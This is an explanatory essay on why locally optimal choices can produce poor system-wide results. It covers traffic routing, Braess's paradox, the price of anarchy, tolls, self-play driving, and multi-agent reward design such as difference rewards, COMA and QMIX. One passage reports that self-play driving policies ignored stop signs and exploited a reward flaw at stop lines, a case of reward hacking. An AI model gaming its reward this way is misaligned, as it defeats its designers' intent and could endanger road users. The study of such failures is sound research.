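Estimating the benefit of a different policy is difficult because the records show whether released defendants failed to appear, but not whether jailed defendants would have appeared. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail* suggests that because only mistaken releases come to light, decision-makers may become harsher, which a model copying their decisions would reproduce. A model trained on results also lacks the missing outcomes, since it learns only from defendants whom judges chose to release,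 and judges may have noticed something about the others that the records leave out.

Kleinberg and colleagues avoided part of this problem by comparing judges. Cases reach judges more or less at random, and some judges release many more people than others. The researchers took the defendants whom lenient judges had released and used the model to choose some of them to jail, until the jailing rate matched that of a stricter judge. They could then compare crime rates because they knew what each of those defendants had done after release. The method gives persuasive evidence about jailing more people than the lenient judges did, but much weaker evidence about releasing people whom nearly every judge would jail.

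The 24.7% is an estimate for a policy that no court had tried, and it depends on what the metric includes. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that the scope of the payoff has to be specified. For example, if judges also weigh how serious a possible offence would be, a policy that only prevents missed court dates might be worth less to them than the estimate suggests, so it would be wrong to treat the full gap as judicial error.

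### Learning to drive without human examples

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy without any human data. In their simulator, Gigaflow, up to 150 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians share a small town, and copies of the same network control all of them. Training covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, and took under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors.

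The resulting policy was tested only in simulation, where it beat the best earlier systems on three standard driving benchmarks, including systems built or trained specifically for one of them. On the benchmark drawn from Waymo's recordings, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed all the collisions and judged that the policy could have avoided five. In the simulator's own traffic, with every driver set to be cautious, a vehicle averaged 17.5 years of driving between incidents.

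Each agent in this work earns points for reaching its own destination and loses them for faults such as collisions, leaving the road, harsh acceleration and crossing a stop line at a red light. It loses none for delaying others. The agents still learned to merge in turn and clear gridlocks, presumably because a jam also delays the drivers stuck in it. Private and shared interests don't always coincide so well (in Braess's paradox, a new road makes everybody's journey longer), and the study didn't measure travel time across the whole town. It is good evidence that training on results can work without human examples, but it doesn't test a system-wide metric.

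*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports on a later attempt, in which researchers trained policies in a similar way on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use them. These policies fell short of Gigaflow's results on two of the same benchmarks. They ignored stop signs and exploited a flaw in the reward at traffic-light stop lines. They also relied too much on other vehicles to cooperate, a natural result of training only with copies of themselves.

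### Imitation as a starting point or a restraint

Developers often combine the two methods. Copying gives a learner a reasonable policy to start from, so it tries some good actions early. AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, began with a network that predicted human moves and then improved it by self-play, with winning as the goal. The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the original. Yet the original worked better as a source of candidate moves for AlphaGo's search, probably because people consider a wider range of promising moves.

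Imitation can also restrain a policy while it trains on results. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, first trained a copy on 30 minutes of recorded human driving and froze it. They then trained a new policy by self-play, with a reward of +1 for reaching its destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. To the usual training loss they added a penalty:

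λ E[Σ τ(a) log(τ(a)/π(a))]

Here τ(a) is the frozen copy's probability of taking action a, π(a) is the new policy's probability of taking it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The average is over situations that the new policy reaches. The sum inside the brackets, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two policies agree and grows large when the new policy rarely does something that people often do. If the copy yields at a junction 80% of the time, the divergence is about 0.03 for a policy that yields 70% of the time and about 1.36 for one that yields 10% of the time.

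Cornelisse and colleagues tested the policies among replayed human drivers in 10,000 new scenarios. The penalty reduced the share of scenarios in which the policy was at fault for a collision from 2.1% to 0.7%. A leading imitation model, trained on 52 days of driving, was at fault in 1.6%, even though its driving resembled people's more closely on a standard measure of realism. However, the policy left the road more often with the penalty, in 1.4% of scenarios compared with 0.6% without it. Replayed drivers also can't react to the policy's car, so results might differ in real traffic.

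*SPACeR* (2025) uses a large model of human driving for the same purpose, on the grounds that policies that only maximise reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate with people. Language model developers use a similar penalty to limit reward hacking.

The penalty applies to any departure from human habits, whether dangerous or useful. On the ring road, a policy anchored to ordinary drivers would incur a penalty for every gap it allowed to open. With λ set high enough, the policy would close the gaps and bring back the wave.

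## Why the best local decisions can add up to a poor whole

A driver on the ring road who closes a gap gains a little but makes the drivers behind brake and use more fuel. This is an external cost, meaning harm that a decision does to people other than the decision-maker. When external costs are large, everyone can make the best decision for themselves and the overall result can still be poor.

Traffic researchers describe the problem by comparing two states that John Wardrop set out in 1952. In an equilibrium, no driver can shorten their own journey by changing route while everyone else keeps theirs. In the system optimum, the total travel time of all drivers is as low as possible. The optimum is best only by that measure, and *Modeling Network Congestion under Demand Uncertainty Using Wardrop Principles* (2026) shows that the equilibrium can have lower worst-case congestion.

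Researchers use the term "selfish routing" when drivers take the quickest route for themselves. The term also fits a vehicle trained with its own travel time as the local reward.

### Pigou's two roads

The economist Arthur Pigou described the simplest case in 1920. In the usual modern version, drivers can take either of two roads between two towns. The wide road always takes an hour. The narrow road takes x hours when a share x of the drivers use it, so it takes half an hour if half of them do. The narrow road is never slower than the wide one, so everyone takes it, and every journey takes an hour.

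If half the drivers took the wide road instead, they would still need an hour, but the others would need only 30 minutes. The average would fall to 0.75 hours. No other split does better, because the average is x² + (1 − x), which is lowest at x = ½. But this split isn't an equilibrium, since anyone on the wide road could save almost 30 minutes by switching.

At the equilibrium, a driver who moved to the wide road would arrive no later and would save the other drivers an hour in total. The driver's own journey time doesn't reflect that saving, so the driver has no reason to move.

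### Braess's paradox

In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that a new road can make everybody's journey longer. In the standard example, 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End through either town A or town B. The stretches from Start to A and from B to End are narrow, and each takes T/100 minutes when T drivers use it. The stretches from A to End and from Start to B are wide, and each takes 45 minutes however many drivers use it.

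The drivers divide evenly between the two routes. Each narrow stretch then takes 2,000/100 = 20 minutes, and every journey takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

Now the authorities open a link from A to B that takes no time at all. The first driver to use it needs about 20 + 20 = 40 minutes and saves 25, so others follow. Even with all 4,000 drivers on it, a narrow stretch takes only 40 minutes, while a wide one takes 45, so the link is quicker whatever the other drivers do. Once everyone uses it, every journey takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes, and a driver who went back to an old route would need 85.

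To find the optimum with the link open, let n be the number of drivers on each narrow stretch. Then 2n − 4,000 drivers cross the link, and the other 8,000 − 2n each use one wide stretch. The total travel time in minutes is

2 × n × n/100 + 45 × (8,000 − 2n)

This is lowest at n = 2,250, where 500 drivers cross the link and each narrow stretch takes 22.5 minutes.

| Situation | Drivers on the link | Minutes by the link | Minutes by the old routes | Average |
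|---|---|---|---|---|
| No link | – | – | 65 | 65 |
| Link, selfish choice | 4,000 | 80 | 85 (nobody takes them) | 80 |
| Link, system optimum | 500 | 45 | 67.5 | 64.7 |

So the link can shorten the average journey by about 20 seconds, if somebody limits its use. Only the 500 drivers who cross it save time. The other 3,500 each take 2.5 minutes longer than before the link opened, and the average isn't enough to judge whether that is fair.

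In *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, Youn, Jeong and Gastner (2007) looked for such links on maps of real cities. They simulated heavy traffic between two points in Boston and closed each of the network's 246 street segments in turn. Most closures made journeys longer, but six made them shorter. They found seven such segments in London and twelve in New York, though a different pair of points could produce a different list.

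A real case in Stuttgart looks similar. After investment in new roads in 1969, traffic did not improve until the city closed a section of them. Before-and-after comparisons like this are suggestive at best, since some people may have stopped driving.

### A limit on the loss

The price of anarchy is the total travel time at equilibrium divided by the total at the optimum. It is 1/0.75 = 4/3 in Pigou's example and 80/64.7, or about 1.24, in Braess's. In 2002 the computer scientists Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that it is at most 4/3 in a network of any size or layout if delays are linear. Delays are linear when each road takes af + b minutes with f drivers using it, where neither a nor b is negative.

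A later proof is short enough to give here. Write l(f) for a road's delay at flow f. Let f be the flow on a road at equilibrium and g the flow on the same road at the optimum. Suppose every road's delay stayed frozen at its equilibrium value while the drivers moved to their routes in the optimum. At equilibrium they were all on a quickest route already, so the move could not reduce the total:

Σ f l(f) ≤ Σ g l(f)

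The right-hand side is the optimum's flows at the equilibrium's delays. It exceeds the optimum's true total, Σ g l(g), by at most the sum of a × g × (f − g) over all roads. The two numbers g and f − g add up to f, so their product is at most f²/4. The excess on each road is therefore at most af²/4, which is no more than a quarter of f l(f). Adding up the roads,

equilibrium total ≤ optimum total + ¼ × equilibrium total

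and so the equilibrium total is at most 4/3 of the optimum total. Pigou's example reaches the limit because the narrow road has no fixed delay (b = 0) and carries exactly half as much traffic at the optimum as at equilibrium.

The limit depends on the delays being linear. Suppose Pigou's narrow road takes x⁴ hours, so it stays fast until it is nearly full and then slows sharply. Everyone still takes it and needs an hour. But if a third of the drivers took the other road, the rest would need only about 12 minutes. The lowest possible average is 0.465 hours, so the price of anarchy is about 2.15. *Data-Driven Models of Selfish Routing* (2020) gives this as the worst case for the delay formula that road engineers normally use. With x¹⁰ the ratio is about 3.5, and it grows without limit as the power rises.

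Most networks are far from their worst case. *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025), a textbook, gives an example where 50 drivers choose between a road that takes 10 + x minutes with x drivers on it and another that takes 20 + x. At equilibrium, 30 drivers take the first road and 20 the second, and everyone needs 40 minutes. Moving the equivalent of 2.5 drivers to the second road minimizes the average travel time, but saves only 15 seconds per driver on average. Each driver adds a large total delay for the others, but this delay is fairly similar on both roads, so drivers who ignore it still split between the roads in nearly the best way.

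### How much real cities lose

Researchers estimate the loss in a city by computing both the equilibrium and the optimum from a road map, a table of trips and a delay formula. Youn and colleagues assumed that all the traffic in each city travelled between two places, such as Harvard Square and Boston Common. *The Loss of Efficiency Caused by Agents' Uncoordinated Routing in Transport Networks* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2014) used census data on commuting in three Californian counties. *Understanding congested travel in urban areas* (Çolak, Lima and González, 2016) estimated morning trips in five urban areas from mobile phone records.

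| Study | Place | Travel time above the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Youn and colleagues | Boston, New York, London | up to 30%, 28% and 24% |
| Çolak and colleagues | San Francisco Bay Area, Rio de Janeiro, Lisbon, Porto, Boston | about 8%, 8%, 7%, 6% and 5% |
| Xu and colleagues | Santa Clara, San Francisco, Alameda | up to 4.3%, 4.1% and 3.3% |

The two Boston figures, 30% and 5%, differ partly because Youn and colleagues reported the worst case they found at any traffic volume, for one pair of places, while Çolak and colleagues averaged over all the estimated commuters in the region. The delay formulas probably matter as well. In Youn and colleagues' formula, driving a road that carries 20% more traffic than its capacity takes about 2.2 times as long as driving it empty, compared with about 1.3 times as long under the formula's usual settings.

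The loss also depends on the volume of traffic, and in two studies it was largest at intermediate volumes. When Xu and colleagues halved the traffic in San Francisco, the loss fell from 4.1% to 2.1%. When they doubled it instead, the loss fell to 1%. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) reports the same pattern for Sioux Falls, a standard test network, where the loss is zero below about 37,000 trips per hour, then rises, and shrinks towards zero in heavy traffic.

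Youn and colleagues explain why. With linear delays, the equilibrium flows turn out to be those that minimise

Σ (½af² + bf)

while the optimum minimises the total travel time,

Σ (af² + bf)

In light traffic the bf terms dominate, and they are the same in both sums. In very heavy traffic the squared terms dominate, and because those in one sum are half those in the other, the same flows minimise both. The two states differ most at intermediate traffic levels. A price of anarchy near 1 may therefore mean only that rerouting can't help, not that traffic is moving well.

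Percentages in this literature can also have different denominators. Çolak and colleagues estimate that selfish routing causes 16–28% of the time lost to congestion, which in Rio de Janeiro comes to 2.6 minutes of a journey of nearly 35 minutes. Such small savings per trip add up across a city. The 4.1% in San Francisco amounts to 1,073 hours of extra travel in one hour of the morning peak, and *Wardropian Cycles make traffic assignment both optimal and fair by eliminating price-of-anarchy* (Hoffmann, Bujak and colleagues, 2025) puts the loss in Barcelona at 670 vehicle-hours.

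All these figures assume that drivers find the quickest routes, and many probably don't. *The impact of digital navigation on travel behaviour* cites a modelling study of Rio around the 2016 Olympics in which keeping to habitual routes took up to 7% longer than either selfish or system-wide routing. *How bad is selfish routing in practice?* (2017) avoids the assumption by using recorded journeys of students in Singapore, some by car and some by public transport, to calculate upper and lower bounds on the loss. For a whole city on an ordinary morning, a loss of 3% to 8% from selfish routing seems more representative than 30%.

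### What navigation apps change

A navigation app gives drivers better information about the quickest route, so it should move traffic towards the equilibrium. The information helps drivers who had been choosing badly, but it gives them no reason to consider anyone else's delay.

*The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024) simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome. The share of drivers following routes recommended by services such as Google Maps, Bing Maps and TomTom ranged from 0% to 100%, and the other drivers took imperfect versions of the fastest route. In heavy traffic, the first users of an app reduced average carbon dioxide emissions per vehicle. As more drivers used it, their routes converged on the same main roads, and in many cases the benefit shrank.

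When every driver in Rome used the same navigation service, four of the six services raised emissions by 0.5% to 9.1% compared with using no app. In Milan, Google Maps and the TomTom services still cut emissions by 19–22% at full adoption. A TomTom setting that accounts for each driver's fuel consumption followed the same general pattern, because economical routes become congested too.

The simulated services based their routes on typical traffic conditions and could not react to the jams they caused. Cornacchia and colleagues expect that feedback between apps and drivers would make the concentration worse, but they didn't simulate it. Live traffic data might instead spread drivers out more than in the simulation.

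Google has since tested a small step towards the optimum on real roads (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026, *The power of collaboration*). In each of ten US cities, the researchers chose about 100 often-congested road segments. For six months they switched Google Maps between its normal routing and a version that steered trips away from those segments when another route took a similar time. The change affected fewer than 2% of observed trips. Speeds rose by about 2% on the chosen segments and by about 0.35% on all affected roads, including those that received the diverted traffic.

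This is direct evidence that ordinary route recommendations leave some negative externalities uncorrected, and that correcting a few of them need not delay the diverted drivers much. The experiment doesn't measure the whole loss, because it rerouted few trips, and only where the alternative was about as quick. Reducing the loss further would mean asking some drivers to accept longer journeys, and they might refuse. *Route Recommendations for Traffic Management Under Learned Partial Driver Compliance* (2025) therefore proposes learning from data how drivers respond to different recommendations, and accounting for likely refusals when planning.

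### Charging drivers for the delay they cause

Selfish choice leads to the optimum if every driver has to pay for the delay they cause to others. On a road with flow f and delay l(f), one more driver slows each of the f drivers there by l′(f), the increase in delay per extra driver. The right charge is therefore

f × l′(f)

which for the narrow roads in both examples equals the driver's own travel time.

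In Pigou's example, each driver on the narrow road then spends x hours travelling and pays a charge worth x hours. The total equals the hour on the wide road when x = ½, so the drivers split evenly. In Braess's example, each narrow stretch at the optimum takes 22.5 minutes and carries a charge worth another 22.5. The route over the link totals 45 + 45 = 90 minutes in time and charges. The old routes also total 22.5 + 22.5 + 45 = 90, so nobody gains by switching, and 500 drivers cross the link.

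The charge works in general because travel time plus the charge, l(f) + f l′(f), is the amount by which one more driver raises the road's total travel time, f l(f). Each driver therefore picks the route that adds least to the total. As long as each extra driver on a road adds at least as much as the one before, the resulting equilibrium minimizes total travel time.

Charges alone do not make drivers better off. In Braess's example, each driver's travel time and charge add up to the equivalent of 90 minutes, compared with 80 minutes before the charge. Society benefits through the revenue, worth about 25 minutes per driver, but drivers gain only if the authorities return it or spend it on something drivers value. A charge in money also affects rich and poor drivers differently. In a model of Zurich, *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025) found that the best toll depends on how one compares costs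 between groups of road users. Hoffmann and colleagues propose that drivers take turns on the slower routes instead of paying tolls.

A partial charge can achieve much of the gain. If Pigou's drivers are charged for only a fifth of the delay they cause, 83% of them take the narrow road and the average journey takes 0.86 hours. This achieves more than half of the possible improvement. Çolak and colleagues similarly found that drivers in their five cities realised a large part of the potential savings when they gave modest weight to the delay they caused others.

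The estimated benefit of charges depends on how drivers are assumed to choose routes without them. Arp, van Vreumingen and colleagues (2020), in *Metaheuristic macro scale traffic flow optimisation from urban movement data*, report a 62.6% reduction in travel time from charges in central Tokyo. But without charges, the drivers in their model take the shortest route by distance and ignore congestion. Much of the reduction may come from making drivers respond to congestion at all, so the figure is weak evidence about the effects of selfish routing.

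The designer of a learning system has an easier job than a city in one respect. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, point out that regulators have to work with the preferences people already have, whereas a designer can choose an artificial agent's entire reward. A designer can subtract the delay each vehicle causes others from that vehicle's reward, without collecting or returning any money. Difference rewards are one way to do this for agents that learn.

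The delay is hard to calculate. *Real-time marginal cost estimation for eco-routing navigation guidance*, from the University of Minnesota Center for Transportation Studies, describes a project that uses this kind of cost to choose routes that minimise the system's total environmental cost. The method is guaranteed to find those routes if the cost estimates are correct, but the project approximates the costs because they are hard to calculate.

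### When local optimisation is enough

Local optimisation works when local decisions do no harm elsewhere in the system, or too little to change which decision is best. The clearest case is a system whose parts don't interact. If two junctions are so far apart that neither affects traffic at the other, the total delay is the sum of two independent delays, so reducing either one reduces the total.

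More often the parts interact, but the effect fades with distance. Suppose a signal's choice affects delay at its own junction, half as much at the next junction along the road, a quarter as much at the one after, and so on. A reward that covers only the signal's own junction captures half of the total effect. A reward that also covers the next three junctions captures 94%. On a grid, the effect has to fade faster for these rewards to capture as much of the total, because the number of junctions grows with distance.

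That may be partly why Zhao and Li's 196 signals did well with rewards from their own junction or a small neighbourhood. One local rule, max-pressure control, can even be proved to keep queues across a network stable under certain assumptions, one of which is that roads never fill up. Real roads do fill up, and a queue that reaches back to the previous junction blocks traffic there, so one signal's choice can affect junctions far away. Local rewards are therefore least reliable in severe congestion, which is what a city most wants to fix.

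An agent may also bear most of the harm it causes. *Congestion and the market structure of fleets* (Boffa, Ceesay and Iozzi, 2026) notes that a fleet operator has a reason to reduce congestion when its own vehicles delay each other. Suppose a single operator controls all of Pigou's drivers and minimises their total travel time. It sends half of them down each road, and the average trip takes 0.75 hours. With two equal fleets, each minimising the total for its own drivers, two-thirds of the traffic takes the narrow road and the average rises to 0.78 hours. With ten fleets it is 0.92 hours, close to the full hour that the trip takes when each driver chooses individually.

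Large navigation services could play a similar role if they minimised their users' combined travel time instead of each user's separately. *Fragmented Obedient Equilibria in Routing Games* (2026) models rival planners of this kind, whose users follow a recommendation only if it is close enough to their own best route.

### One goal, different information

Removing the conflict of interest doesn't guarantee a good result. In *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972), the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner set out a theory of groups whose members share a goal but have different information. A set of traffic lights with a team reward is such a group.

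Suppose traffic lights A and B release vehicles onto the same bridge. In each cycle, each light independently has a 50% chance of having a group of vehicles waiting, and it detects only its own vehicles. Releasing only A's group saves 10 vehicle-minutes of delay, and releasing only B's saves 20. Releasing both blocks the bridge and adds 30 vehicle-minutes of delay. Both lights receive the total vehicle-minutes saved as their reward, with added delay counted as negative.

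| Rule | Average saving per cycle (vehicle-minutes) |
|---|---|
| Only A ever releases its group | 5 |
| Only B ever releases its group | 10 |
| Each releases its group whenever it has one | 0 |
| The lights share their readings, and B has priority | 12.5 |

Training can get stuck at the rule in which only A releases traffic. The average shared score falls from 5 to 0 if B also releases its group or if A stops releasing its own, so neither light can improve the score alone, even though swapping roles would double it. Radner proved in 1962 that a team can't get stuck like this if its payoff is smooth and concave, which roughly means that a compromise between two plans does at least as well as the average of the two. The lights have no such compromise, because each either releases its group or holds it.

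Even the better rule, under which only B releases traffic, wastes the quarter of cycles in which vehicles are waiting at A and none at B. Light A can't distinguish those cycles from cycles in which B is about to release its own group. Changing the reward can't fix this, because each light's reward is already the full total. A data connection between the lights would save 2.5 vehicle-minutes per cycle.

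## Turning one system-wide score into a signal for each agent

Traffic lights that share a team reward have the same goal, but each light has to learn from a score that mostly reflects the other lights' choices. Suppose a city's score is the sum of the scores at 196 junctions, and each junction's score has a standard deviation of 1 point from run to run, independently of the rest. The variances add up to 196, so the team reward has a standard deviation of √196, or 14 points, which is 14 times the noise from one junction.

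Suppose one light has two timing options, and the better one raises the score at its own junction by half a point. If the light's reward is the junction's score, it takes about 32 trials of each option for the difference between the two averages to be twice its standard error. If the reward is the city's total instead, the comparison takes 196 times as many trials, or about 6,300 of each option. The other lights keep changing their policies in the meantime, so the early trials may be out of date by the end.

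*Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Yang and Liu, 2026) measured this noise in a simple game where agents choose among resources and share the penalty for congestion. The variance of one agent's gradient estimate rose from 8.9 with 5 agents to about 5,700 with 1,500, growing somewhat faster than the number of agents.

A shared score can also discourage an agent from learning. In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) give the example of two footballers rewarded for the number of goals their team scores. If one is already the better shot, the team does worse when the other shoots, so the weaker player learns not to shoot. Sunehag and colleagues call this the "lazy agent" problem, and they saw it when they trained a single network to control two agents.

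### Two requirements for a private reward

Wolpert and Tumer describe designing a learning system as an inverse problem. The designer starts from the desired result and looks for incentives that will produce it, whereas economists usually start from people's incentives and work out what will happen.

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, set two requirements for each agent's reward. The first is that it should be factored: if one agent changes its action and all the others keep theirs, the agent's reward should rise only when the system-wide score rises. Let z be the actions of all the agents, G(z) the system-wide score and g_i(z) the reward of agent i. For any z and z′ that differ only in agent i's action,

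g_i(z) ≥ g_i(z′) if and only if G(z) ≥ G(z′)

The second requirement is learnability. An agent's reward should depend mostly on its own action and as little as possible on everyone else's.

Wolpert and colleagues point out that private rewards can lead to a very poor result even when they add up to the system-wide score. Adding up ensures that the score rises whenever all the rewards rise together, but this weaker condition doesn't stop an agent from raising its own reward while lowering the score. On the Braess network, for example, the drivers' travel times add up to the total travel time, yet each driver's own best choice makes the total worse.

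| Reward | Factored? | Learnability |
|---|---|---|
| Local reward | Only if harm to others never changes which action is best | High |
| Team reward | Always | Low, and lower in larger systems |
| Difference reward | Always, if it covers everything the action changes | Usually much higher than for a team reward |

Tumer and Wolpert explain in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* that the two requirements usually conflict. A reward that accounts for an action's effects on other agents also tends to depend on what those agents do.

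Even perfectly factored rewards don't guarantee the best result. The two lights at the bridge had a factored reward and could still get stuck with only light A releasing its vehicles, because both had to change at once to improve the score.

### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

The difference reward keeps the system-wide score but subtracts the part that doesn't depend on the agent:

D_i(z) = G(z) − G(z without i)

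The second term is the score with agent i's action removed, or replaced by a fixed default, while everyone else's actions stay the same. Agent i can't affect this term. If it switches from action a to action b, the term cancels:

D_i(b) − D_i(a) = G(b) − G(a)

The agent's reward therefore changes by exactly as much as the system-wide score, so it is factored. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) uses this property to design rewards for routers in a data network. A team reward would also be factored, but every router would have to receive the throughput of the whole network at every step.

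The subtraction also reduces noise. If a light affects only its own junction, the scores of the other 195 junctions are the same in both terms and cancel out, so the noise falls from 14 points to about 1.

If G is minus the total travel time on the Braess network, a driver's difference reward is minus the full cost of the trip, which is the driver's own travel time plus the delay the trip causes everyone else. On a narrow stretch, that delay equals the driver's own travel time, as it did for the road charge, so the full cost is 80 minutes in the selfish state and 45 at the optimum. A driver on a wide stretch delays nobody, so the full cost there is the 45-minute travel time.

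| State | Own time by the link | Own time by an outer route | Full cost by the link | Full cost by an outer route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish: all 4,000 drivers on the link | 80 | 85 | 160 | 125 |
| Optimum: 500 drivers on the link | 45 | 67.5 | 90 | 90 |

In the selfish state, a driver rewarded for their own travel time stays on the link because it saves them 5 minutes. With a difference reward, the same driver's reward improves by 35 minutes if they leave it. At the optimum, a driver adds 90 minutes to total travel time on any route, so nobody gains by switching. Travel time and road charges combined also came to 90 minutes for each driver.

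A team reward would also favour leaving the link, but a driver would struggle to learn this from experience. Suppose everyone normally takes the link and each driver tries an outer route on 1% of trips. One driver's switch saves 35 minutes in total, but the other drivers' experiments make the total vary by about 220 minutes from day to day. The difference reward for taking the link varies by only about 8 seconds.

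### The bar experiment

Wolpert and colleagues tested the three kinds of reward on a version of the El Farol bar problem, which the economist Brian Arthur introduced in 1994. Each week, 168 agents independently choose one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with x visitors scores x·e^(−x/6), which is highest at six visitors and falls towards zero as more people come. The system-wide score is the sum of the seven nights' scores.

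Each agent kept an estimate of the reward for every night. After a visit, it moved that night's estimate towards the reward it received. It usually chose a night with a high estimate but sometimes tried others at random, and did so less often over time. The experiment used this procedure with three rewards: an equal share of the score for the agent's own night, the team reward, and the difference reward. The learning curves are averages over 50 runs.

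| Reward | Typical average score at week 2,000 | Weeks to reach the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share of own night's score | 3.25 | Never; the score fell over time |
| Team reward | 6.01 | 6,500 |
| Difference reward | 13.05 | Under 220 |

The best possible score is about 13.2. To reach it, six agents must attend on each of six nights, and the other 132 must attend on the seventh. The agents with difference rewards learned to do this, while those with equal shares spread out evenly over the week, at about 24 a night.

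Consider an agent on the crowded night that could move to a night with six visitors. Its equal share would rise from almost nothing to 0.31, so it would move. Its difference reward would be the change in that night's score when attendance rises from six to seven, which is about −0.03, so it would stay where it is. (The system-wide score gives no weight to the comfort of the 132, since a packed night scores about the same as an empty one.)

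In a second version, only one night of the week counted towards the score. The agents with team rewards took 1,250 weeks to reach the optimum, about five times as long as those with difference rewards. The team reward eventually worked in both versions, as one would expect from a signal that is right on average but very noisy. In this second version, the team reward worked well in small groups and worse in larger ones, while group size had little effect on the difference reward.

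The difference reward needed less information too. An agent needed only the attendance on its own night, because the other six nights cancel out.

This calculation suits the bar because one agent's choice doesn't directly change another's. In *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer removed this independence by adding "followers" that always attended on the same night as their "leader". Calculating a leader's difference reward removed the leader from the record but left its followers on the night they had copied, a combination that could never occur. When the payoffs were chosen to make this error as damaging as possible, leaders that maximised their difference rewards drove the system-wide score to its minimum.

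The researchers fixed this with a program that identified agents with correlated choices and put them in groups of three, with one difference reward per group. The score then quickly rose to its best value. The same problem could easily arise in traffic. If one deleted a gap-closing car from a recording of the ring road but left the cars behind it braking as before, the calculation would leave out most of the harm that car caused.

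### Estimating the difference

To calculate a difference reward exactly, a designer needs either a formula for the score or a simulator that can replay the same moment with one action changed. A city can't replay real traffic, and replaying it in a simulator takes a lot of computation when there are many agents, since 196 lights need 196 extra simulations for every step.

Choosing the default action is another difficulty. One can remove a driver from a road network, but a traffic light always shows something, and it isn't obvious which phase should count as its absence. The reward is factored whichever default is chosen, but the amount of noise can vary a great deal with the choice.

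Tumer and Wolpert compared two versions on a problem in which up to 1,000 agents each decide whether to include one faulty measuring device in a set, with the aim of making the devices' errors cancel out. One version subtracted the score with the agent's choice replaced by a fixed default, and the other subtracted the average score over the agent's possible choices. With 1,000 agents, the second version beat a simple search by up to a factor of twenty, and it was the only method whose advantage over random choice grew with the number of agents.

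Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, combined this averaging with a neural network that replaces the simulator. Their method, COMA, trains a "critic", a network that estimates the return Q(s, u) from the state of the whole system, s, and the actions of all the agents, u. To judge agent i's action, it subtracts a counterfactual baseline:

A_i = Q(s, u) − Σ π_i(a) Q(s, u with i's action replaced by a)

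The sum runs over every action a available to agent i, weighted by its probability under the agent's current policy π_i, so no default action is needed.

Suppose the critic estimates a city-wide delay of 5,040 minutes if a light gives a long green and 5,030 if it gives a short one, with all other lights' actions fixed. Reward is negative delay, and the light chooses each option half the time, so the baseline is −5,035. Subtracting the baseline gives a signal of −5 for the long green and +5 for the short one. If the other lights' actions are worse and both delays rise by 200 minutes, the baseline falls by 200 and these signals don't change.

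Like the baseline in the single-light example, COMA's baseline doesn't depend on the action the agent took, so it leaves the average gradient unchanged. COMA still improves the team's score, but with less noise, provided the critic's estimates are good. The critic is needed only during training. Afterwards, each agent acts on its own observations.

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA in small battles in the computer game StarCraft, where each unit had its own controller and a limited field of view. All units received the same reward, based mainly on damage inflicted and suffered. The table gives the average percentage of battles won.

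| Units on each side | Separate critics (better of two versions) | Central critic, ordinary baseline | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 56 | 83 | 87 |
| 5 marines | 63 | 71 | 81 |
| 5 wraiths | 57 | 76 | 82 |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 27 | 39 | 47 |

The last two columns differ only in the baseline, so the counterfactual comparison added 4 to 10 percentage points. That is good evidence for teams of up to five agents, but little evidence for teams of hundreds. The critic has to learn how the result depends on every agent's actions, which Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, consider impractical with more than a handful of agents.

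### Splitting a shared value into parts

Another approach is to learn a separate value for each agent. In value-decomposition networks, or VDN, Sunehag and colleagues assume that the team's expected return is roughly a sum:

Q_total = Q_1 + Q_2 + … + Q_n

Each Q_i is a neural network that receives only agent i's observations and action. Training adjusts all the networks to reduce the error between their sum and the team's results, so the individual networks don't need their own targets. Each agent then chooses the action with the highest Q_i, and together these choices give the highest possible sum. In a range of two-player maze games, this worked better than training the agents independently on the team reward or controlling both from one network.

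A sum of one value per agent can't represent every team problem. Suppose two agents each choose A or B, and the team scores 0 if both choose A, 1 if they choose differently, and 8 if both choose B. If the team score were a sum of one value for each agent's choice, the scores for AA and BB would add up to the same total as those for AB and BA, but here the totals are 8 and 2.

QMIX, the method of Rashid and colleagues, replaces the sum with a neural network that can combine the parts in more complicated ways, under one condition:

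∂Q_total/∂Q_i ≥ 0 for every agent i

This means raising one agent's value never lowers the team's. If each agent chooses the action with its highest Q_i, together they still get the highest Q_total, much as a factored reward keeps an agent's gains in line with the system's. QMIX enforces the condition by allowing no negative weights in the combining network. It can represent the example above, since B is better for each agent whatever the other does. In a larger set of StarCraft battles, QMIX learned faster and performed better than VDN, COMA and independent learning.

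It still can't represent a problem in which an agent's best action depends on what another is doing at the same moment. This happens at the bridge when both lights have vehicles waiting. Each light should release its group if the other holds and hold if the other releases, so no pair of fixed values can rank the actions correctly in every case.

Yang and Liu argue that difference rewards, COMA and QMIX all suffer from noise that grows with the number of agents, because they start from the shared result. This seems right for methods that have to learn each agent's share from noisy totals, but too strong for an exactly calculated difference reward when actions have only local effects, because everything outside the affected area cancels out.

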